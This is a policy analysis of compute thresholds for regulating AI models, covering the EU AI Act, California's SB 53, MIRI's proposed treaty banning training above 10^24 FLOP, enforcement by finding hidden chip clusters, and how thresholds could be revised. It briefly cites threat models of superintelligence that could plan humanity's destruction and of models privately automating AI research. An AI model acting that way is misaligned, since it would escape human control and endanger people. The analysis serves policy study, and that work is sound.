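Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. According to the summary in *Beyond Training*, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also thought thresholds ignored ways of improving a model after training. At the time, several models were already above the EU's threshold, no known model had passed the US one, and OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model.

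Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misrepresented how laws use compute, arguing that the American order and the AI Act mostly treated it as an initial filter. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk only gradually. They accepted that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, but thought other laws could partly deal with them.

The evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Hooker was right that inference would matter, and GPT-5 shows that a model can be more capable than another that used more training compute. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as an initial filter still works for models above the threshold, because a regulator can test those and exempt the harmless ones. But the filter misses V4-Flash, which is below the threshold. Their suggestion that other laws could cover dangerous low-compute models also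 looks weak in ESM3's case, because the paper on ESM3 finds that the EU's export controls, one obvious alternative, do not list biological AI models.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes the third view and proposes that compute set "a floor, not a ceiling". A model trained with a lot of compute would automatically face a minimum level of control, and tests for dangerous capabilities could raise that level for any model.

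Hooker's broader claim, that no amount of compute marks a clear change in risk, is harder to settle. AISI compared models by release date, not by compute. GLM-5.2 did better than V4-Pro on AISI's tests, although GLM-5 had used less compute than V4-Pro. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and GLM-5.2's own compute is unknown. A proper test would give the same hacking and biology tasks to many models of similar age whose compute is known. That is difficult for the models that matter most, because the leading companies keep their compute secret.

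### How well each threshold works

No single compute threshold could correctly sort the models discussed above. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is much less capable than V4-Flash but took about 20 times as much compute as V4-Flash's pre-training, so any threshold low enough to cover V4-Flash would also cover Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers only Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It therefore misses a dangerous model if both are dangerous, covers a harmless one if both are harmless, and makes both errors if only V4-Flash is dangerous.

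A threshold of 10^26 covers few models needlessly, because few are known to exceed it. It probably covers some of the most capable models at any given time, since the companies that make them have the most chips. But it misses every open model in the tables above with a known compute total, and it covers Grok-3, which dates from February 2025 and is very probably less capable than V4-Pro. California's law is therefore better for watching the largest new training runs than for finding every dangerous model.

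The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers more of the leading closed models than a threshold of 10^26 would, including many whose compute is too uncertain to place above or below 10^26. It also covers many outdated models. Open models four to seven months behind the frontier now fall slightly above or below 10^25, depending largely on how much reinforcement learning their developers did. The amount of reinforcement learning is somewhat related to capability, but a model just below the threshold can easily be better at hacking than one just above it.

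A threshold of 10^23 would work badly as a test of danger. It would cover all the language models discussed here, but also hundreds of harmless models, and the downloadable version of ESM3 would still fall below it. The Commission uses this level only to identify general-purpose models, a purpose it suits better because it separates substantial language models from small experiments.

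## The case for levels far below 10^25 FLOP

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5 and every other capable open language model whose compute fell just short of the EU's threshold. Researchers at MIRI proposed such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It starts from the argument in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction.

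### Bans and monitoring levels

Other advocates of a ban would set the threshold much higher. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), would start with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used to train a model. Even Grok 4 used only about half that much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, reports that *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, also sets its ban at 10^27 FLOP.

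*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, describes how to enforce a pause but doesn't choose a compute level for one. Koopmanschap and Barten also list it as proposing a ban at 10^25, but it mentions that figure only as an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals, above which a model would get more scrutiny. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had earlier drafted a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

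| Law or proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | None | 10^25 | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | 10^26 | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents allowed only in monitored facilities |
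| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No level chosen | Cites 10^25 from other proposals | Chips that stop at a set number of operations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Speed capped at 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Speed capped at 10^19 FLOP/s |

Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the training code, the data and a compute estimate. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

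Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, but they give a reason for each:

- **10^24** is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that they give for DeepSeek-V3. They expect models of this size to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they want some room for better algorithms.
- **10^23** is meant to prevent large changes to models that already exist, including open ones that nobody can recall.
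- **10^22** is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring them would also show the authorities how fast algorithms were improving.
- **16 H100s** cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of this size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware limit is less effective at enforcing the limit on further training. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the ban on modifying existing models.

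### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a very low ban has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling.
2. Nobody can say in advance how much compute a dangerous model will take.
3. A model can do harm during training or inside the company, before any rule about releases applies.
4. Some of that harm would be permanent.
5. The limit must therefore be well below any model known to be dangerous.

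The evidence that reaching a given capability takes less compute each year is strong, although estimates of the rate differ widely. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year. At that rate, by early 2026, about 13 months after DeepSeek-V3's release, a developer might have been able to match it without exceeding Scher and colleagues' limit.

This premise is a problem for any fixed limit, including a low one. The MIRI paper accepts this, and for that reason would also ban research into better algorithms for general AI. Otherwise the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall threefold a year too, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor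 of 7.2.

**Unpredictable danger.** The MIRI authors would rather limit models by their capabilities, but they say nobody can reliably predict those before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. Both points are right, but neither supports a particular threshold, because someone with no idea where danger begins would have no more reason to choose 10^24 FLOP than 10^21 or 10^26.

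Scher and colleagues base their choice of 10^24 FLOP on experience with models trained with about that much compute, which have seemed safe. But people have used models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 since 2023, and that experience should count too. Advocates of the lower threshold can reply that experience covers only the algorithms of the time, and that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 might be far more capable than GPT-4. That is a good reason to leave a margin, but the size of the margin still depends on a guess about where danger begins.

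**Harm before release.** The main worry in the MIRI paper is a model that can automate AI research, because its developer could use it privately to find better algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. Aguirre points out that a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to use it, and that someone might leak or steal it. These are good reasons to act before training starts, but they do not show that the limit should be low, since a ban at 10^27 FLOP would also apply before training.

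The premise matters more for the MIRI treaty than for a reporting law because the treaty mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control inference as well, which would be more intrusive.

**Permanent harm.** If the harm is human extinction, missing a dangerous model is incomparably worse than stopping a harmless one. The MIRI paper argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

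But these estimates are about superhuman AI, and a single training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is much less likely to cause extinction. Banning that run makes sense only if it might itself be catastrophic or if it is a step along a path that governments must block somewhere. The treaty relies mostly on the second reason. It would prohibit the steps that lead towards the point of no return, on the grounds that the location of that point is unknown.

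Suppose that the first catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is 100 times lower. Better methods would use up that margin in about four years if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, but in only 20 months if they cut it 16-fold a year. At the threefold rate, a 20-year halt would need a margin of about 3.5 billion, so the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, a sixteenth of the compute used to train AlexNet in 2012.

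No usable compute limit could therefore keep dangerous models out of reach for decades on its own. In the MIRI plan, the low limit provides a few years at best, and anything longer depends on the research ban. The ban would be harder to accept than the limit. Even the MIRI plan calls restricting research "normally a bad idea", and enforcing the ban would require monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

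### Harmless models and small developers

The most obvious objection to very low levels is that they cover so many models. The MIRI paper estimates that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and that hundreds were above 10^23.

Some of the models above 10^24 FLOP are small or come from public institutions. Apertus, the Swiss open model, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have banned it. An eight-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good laptop, would reach 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP if trained on 36 trillion tokens, as some small models now are.

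The monitoring level would affect even more people. At the chip speed the MIRI authors assume, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $6,000 to $8,000, which many university groups could afford. Inspectors from two governments would have to approve each run, and their travel might cost more than the computing.

A very low level would still miss some of the models that worry biologists. The downloadable version of ESM3 could be below even the monitoring level, and the developer of the largest version could request the exception for medicine.

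MIRI would reply that people could still use existing general models and build new specialised ones, and that the treaty's purpose is to stop new general models. If the risk is progress towards superintelligence, even a harmless model can add to it. This reply is a stronger argument for stopping a company that tests new methods at scale than for stopping a public institute that repeats published ones, but the treaty would stop both.

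### Models that already exceed the limit

GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the proposed ban would allow, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that arms treaties have often set limits below what countries already had. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

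The comparison has a weakness, because nobody can scrap an open model that people have already copied, as a navy can scrap a ship. The draft allows for this by limiting only further training. For DeepSeek-V3, 10^23 FLOP is about 3 percent of its pre-training compute. Fine-tuning has usually taken about 1 percent, so developers could still improve that model a good deal, with the inspectors' permission. For Llama 3.1 405B, 1 percent is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and using that much in a single run would be illegal.

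The draft applies the limit to each training run, not to the model's total compute. A developer could ask to train the same model in several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, and the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. The EU avoids this problem by counting cumulative compute.

Better tools and longer reasoning can also improve existing models without further training, and the draft acknowledges that a major advance in the use of inference would threaten the agreement.

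### Finding hidden chips

A lower limit is harder to enforce because a smaller cluster can break it. The table uses MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. The last column comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
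| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months | A cooling plant too large for an ordinary building of that size |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to find clusters of 10,000 chips to catch someone who trains for four months, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require them to find clusters of 100.

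In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s use, but missed all four smaller ones. They stress that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But someone who deliberately hid a data centre might also conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that about a million AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after investigators traced most of the others to their owners.

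Scher and colleagues largely agree about the difficulty. They think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would therefore also use sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track, because one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and two or three make most of the special memory that AI chips need.

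Chips that count their own operations would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The MIRI plan would begin with human inspectors who have continuous access to chips.

A low limit also leaves room for inspectors to miss some violations, an advantage the table does not show. Someone who secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the treaty but would probably get a model no better than those that everyone could still use. If danger begins near 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could miss many small violations and still have time to find a dangerous one. But this advantage shrinks as algorithms improve, and an undetected cluster of 1,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three years.

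### More than three years above the proposed limit

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, developers have trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe. This is good evidence that 10^24 FLOP was not catastrophically dangerous with the methods of those years.

The limit in the MIRI paper is meant to be below the dangerous level, so the paper would expect models slightly above it to be harmless. It also argues that waiting for clearer signs of danger would make a halt harder, because there would be more chips to find and governments might have built secret data centres by then.

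This answer is consistent, but it makes the choice of level hard to test, because every year without a catastrophe also fits the theory that danger begins at a slightly higher level. The draft's conditions for ending the halt do not provide a test either. They include a research field with years of success in making AI safe, which could be decades away, but no finding about models of a given size that would justify raising the limit.

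The growth of frontier models since 2025 also makes the original plan less effective. A treaty signed in late 2026 would let companies keep every model they had trained by then, including some far more capable than those of 2025. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on new training would matter less if those models could already help researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expected their plan to work if governments adopted it immediately, but they warned that progress in AI could weaken it. Someone who shares their fears might now focus more on controlling how existing models are used than on the exact limit for new ones.

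### Reporting and stopping

Some people who think today's thresholds are too high want developers to report smaller models. Others want developers to stop training them, a demand that rests on different premises.

| Premise | To lower a reporting threshold to 10^24 | To ban training above 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities need less compute each year | Needed | Needed, and also a reason to restrict research |
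| Nobody can predict where danger begins | Helpful, because reports would provide evidence | Needed, along with the claim that tests during development would come too late |
| Harm can come before release | Needed only for reports due before release | Needed |
| Some harm is permanent | Not needed, since ordinary serious harm is enough | Needed |
| Nearly all countries would comply | Not needed | Needed |
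| The benefits outweigh the costs | Fairly easy to show if the duty is a short notification | Hard to show, because the world would give up almost all larger new general models |

Aguirre wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence because he thinks people could not control it, yet he would require reports only from 10^25 FLOP, the EU's existing level. He concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. For models below his cap, he would rely on licensing and strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The MIRI authors do not trust regulators to make such models safe, because nobody yet knows how. Much of the difference between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP therefore comes from a disagreement about what regulation can achieve.

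A lower reporting threshold is much easier to justify. A government can want to know about models like V4-Flash without believing that they threaten humanity. The MIRI paper estimates that there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 33 above 10^25, so lowering the threshold to 10^24 in mid-2025 would have added roughly 20 to 70 models worldwide. A regulator could handle that many short notifications, but probably not that many full risk assessments.

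## Revising a level once it is set

Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date. As developers use more compute, more unremarkable models exceed it, and as algorithms improve, models below it gain dangerous abilities. The threshold can therefore cover more models that it shouldn't and miss more that it should cover. Raising it reduces the first error but increases the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

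As chips get cheaper, more small companies can afford training runs above the threshold, but the danger of a run of a given size doesn't depend on its cost. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare these companies therefore accepts more risk. The danger from a given capability can fall, for example if defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. For this reason, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to come down.

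| Method | Effect on needless inclusions | Effect on misses | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the number | Fewer | More | How dangerous the released models are |
| Lower the number | More | Fewer | How fast efficiency improves |
| Tie it to the largest run | Old models drop out | More, as models below the threshold improve | The compute of the largest run |
| Count effective compute | More, as weaker developers catch up | Fewer, if the measure is accurate | How well each model performs |
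| Review it periodically | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | What the threshold is for |

Changing a compute threshold is simple, but it can have a large effect on which models are covered. If the EU had raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, 23 of the 25 models with a numerical compute estimate on Epoch AI's list would no longer have been covered. If it had instead lowered the threshold by a factor of three each year from December 2023 to keep up with improvements in algorithms, the threshold would reach about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. That would cover Llama 3 8B and probably hundreds of other models.

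### A tenth of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold avoids repeated amendments. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it an order of magnitude below the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The table applies this threshold to the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which does not include Grok 4.

| Position | Models | Result |
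|---|---|---|
| Below 4 × 10^25 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2, Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, GLM-4, Doubao-pro, Pangu Ultra, Metabrain, and one more each from OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Zhipu | 19 leave |
| At 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 leave if the rule covers only models above the threshold |
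| Above 5 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 | 4 stay |
| No numerical estimate | 8 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown |

Seven of the 12 developers would have no model left in scope: Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco. The other five are all American. One of them, Google, would stay in scope only if Gemini 1.0 Ultra used slightly more training compute than estimated, or if one of Google's models without an estimate used enough.

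In 2024, the same rule would have been stricter than the EU's. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest known run at the time, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, low enough to cover Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Because the threshold rises with the largest run, the law would have to specify whether a model keeps the status it had at release. Outdated models would stay in scope if models keep their status, but otherwise a model could leave scope because another company trained a larger one.

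The main attraction is a steady workload, which Kumar and Manning estimate at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The drawback is that the models below the threshold become more capable very quickly. The next table compares three rules that start at the same level, assuming that the largest run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, and that efficiency improves threefold a year.

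| Years later | Fixed threshold (FLOP) | A tenth of the largest run | Lowered for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

After one year under the one-tenth rule, a developer could train a model with just under 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and stay out of scope. With the better algorithms, that model would perform like one that needed 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of the year, which is more than the largest run at that time used. The developer could release it without notifying the regulator, even though it would be stronger than any model the regulator had examined a year earlier.

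### When nobody knows the largest run

A relative rule also depends on one number that may be wrong. If xAI's chips ran at normal utilisation, training Grok 4 took between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26. At 2.6 × 10^26, the threshold would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude models would come back into scope. If a regulator instead believed the dubious claim that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and GPT-4.5 would drop out. One company's vague statements would therefore determine whether its competitors' models are covered, and a company that exaggerated its compute would raise the threshold for everyone.

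A regulator could demand the figure in confidence, but only from companies under its jurisdiction. Publishing the resulting threshold would also reveal the figure, since anyone could multiply the threshold by ten. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure.

Erben and colleagues offer a version based on the overall growth trend of frontier models, which makes it less sensitive to one mistaken estimate. However, the threshold can then rise faster than the compute developers actually use. Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP when Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and raised it fivefold a year. By December 2026 it would be close to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run. If no developer had trained anything larger, the rule would cover almost no models.

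### Effective compute

Instead of moving the threshold, a regulator could change how it measures models. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that a model's performance would have required without later improvements in algorithms:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning and came out about three years after GPT-4. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the gain over that period is 27-fold, and the model's effective compute is 6.8 × 10^25 in GPT-4-era FLOP. It would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 at any rate of improvement greater than about 1.6-fold a year. A threshold based on effective compute could therefore cover a capable model that the EU's threshold misses.

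Applying an average rate to every model can still rank them in the wrong order. Llama 3.1 405B was released 16 months after GPT-4. At threefold a year, its effective compute is 1.6 × 10^26, more than twice that of V4-Flash, although V4-Flash is the more capable model. At sixfold a year, V4-Flash ranks higher, with 5.4 × 10^26 against Llama's 4.1 × 10^26. Both of Llama's figures also include gains from efficient techniques that Meta did not use.

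To avoid this, a regulator would have to measure each model's performance and work backwards to the compute. Heim and Koessler explain why this is hard. Loss is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to real-world danger. Scores on tests of dangerous skills are a better guide, but they vary with how testers prompt the model, and nobody has settled whether to test before or after fine-tuning.

The measurement also comes too late for a law like the AI Act, whose duties can begin before training, when developers cannot reliably forecast a model's performance.

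Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. They think it works better inside companies, some of which already use it to decide when to test a model during training. They suggest that, with agreed methods, it could become a standard figure built from a fixed basket of tests, something like "GDP per capita" for AI.

### Reviews and who carries them out

A periodic review lets officials consider evidence that no formula includes. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, with outside experts, covering the number of models in scope, recent capability gains and evidence on efficiency. Regulators could also call an extra review after a surprise. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes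 a benchmark-based approach, updated every six months.

At the growth rates used above, the largest run grows 2.2-fold in six months and efficiency improves 1.7-fold, so a twice-yearly review would keep the errors modest. Over two years, the largest run grows 25-fold and efficiency improves ninefold. But frequent changes make planning harder. A developer could begin a run that is in scope, prepare a risk assessment for it, and finish after the threshold has risen, when the assessment is no longer required.

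Officials also need good evidence on algorithmic efficiency, which is expensive to obtain. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators fund their own ablation studies, in which researchers remove one technique at a time and measure how much worse the model gets. More evidence will not help if officials disagree about the threshold's purpose, because faster algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold meant to capture a fixed level of capability, but not one meant to pick out the largest new training runs.

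Existing laws give different people the job of revision:

| Rule | Who revises the threshold | When | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | "When necessary" | Threshold still 10^25 in July 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | "As needed on a regular basis" | No revision took effect before the order's revocation |
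| California's SB 53 | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | Yearly advice from January 2027 | The first advice is due around the start of 2027 |

California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but legislators have to pass them. This is slower than the EU's procedure and gives companies more warning. South Korea's threshold is in an enforcement decree, so the government can change it without a new law.

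### The European dispute

Article 51(3) of the AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects "the state of the art". It can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole text. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it doesn't set a deadline or specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

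Heim and Koessler read the Act as requiring the threshold to follow the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They reason that the drafters would have named a date if they had meant the most advanced models at a particular time. This reading favours a higher threshold, but more efficient algorithms are usually a reason for a lower one, so the article can be cited in support of either change. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters misunderstood the role of hardware, since more efficient chips affect who can afford a training run, not how dangerous the resulting model is.

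One early European worry was that the threshold would cover too few models. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining compute thresholds. Most later pressure was to raise the threshold.

An industry submission from 2025, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the obligations began on 2 August that year. The document, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, is unsigned, but its detailed requests about hosting platforms suggest that it came from a company that both develops models and hosts other companies' models, or from an association of such companies. The submission complained that 10^25 covered less capable models than legislators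 had intended. It also acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss large gains made with little compute, but proposed an optional capability test to address this, not a lower threshold.

According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral was the only European developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and both of its models would have fallen below a threshold of 5 × 10^25. Germany had no models on the list, so the benefit to German firms would have been mostly in the future.

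Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter, was among the experts who supported both revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Developers can already contest this presumption, but the chairs wanted the procedure to be "rapid and reliable". In a statement published with the chapter, they also proposed thresholds based on capabilities and a formal promise to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

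The Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

In October, the Joint Research Centre (2025) released the study in which Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, and said it expected the findings to inform policy. The recommendation is the experts' own. It only loosely fits their aim of singling out 10 to 20 models. In mid-2025, only three models, including Grok 4, had numerical estimates above 10^26. Even if all eight models without a numerical estimate had also been above it, the total would have been 11. The one-tenth rule would have covered between five and 15 models. If the forecasts for 10^26 are right, the total would pass 20 during 2026, so the recommended threshold would match the aim for about a year.

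The Commission then included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, so it planned to review the threshold before developing the alternatives that could make the threshold matter less. By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported, although experts and governments had urged one.

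Legislators could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They left it as it was, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows. The amendments set later dates for high-risk systems, added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement tools, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

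The Commission's power to fine model providers began six days later, with the threshold still at 10^25. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum a survey of recent technical developments, which covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Such a survey could support a revision, but no amending act appears to have followed by late November.

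### Whether raising the threshold would help

The best argument for raising the threshold is that it would let the AI Office's few specialists concentrate on the newest models instead of outdated ones such as GPT-4.

The main objection to raising the threshold is that GPT-4 did not become less dangerous when xAI trained Grok 4. That objection is weak for GPT-4, which adds less to the total danger now that better models are available. It is much stronger for new models trained with similar compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP in spring 2026 would have about 50 times GPT-4's effective compute. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would exclude both models, although only GPT-4 is outdated.

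A fast way to contest classification would better separate the old model from the new one, because the old model's provider could show that it is far behind, while the new model's provider probably could not. This would cut needless inclusions without automatically leaving out more models that should be covered. It would also take up AI Office staff time, and a dangerous model could escape classification once others had moved far enough ahead, a flaw that Hacker and colleagues criticise.

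Raising the threshold would also leave the Commission with less information. Providers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer have to notify the Commission, so it would have to find a dangerous model itself before designating it.

A better revision would set separate thresholds for notification and full risk assessments, which now both start at 10^25. The notification threshold could stay there or go lower, while the assessment threshold could be higher, and capable models between the two could be designated for assessment. The Commission may not be able to do this by changing the current threshold, because the Act attaches notification and the heavier duties to the same classification. Until legislators change that, the closest substitute is to keep the threshold at 10^25, process challenges from providers of outdated models quickly, and publish enforcement priorities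 that put the most capable models first, whatever their compute.
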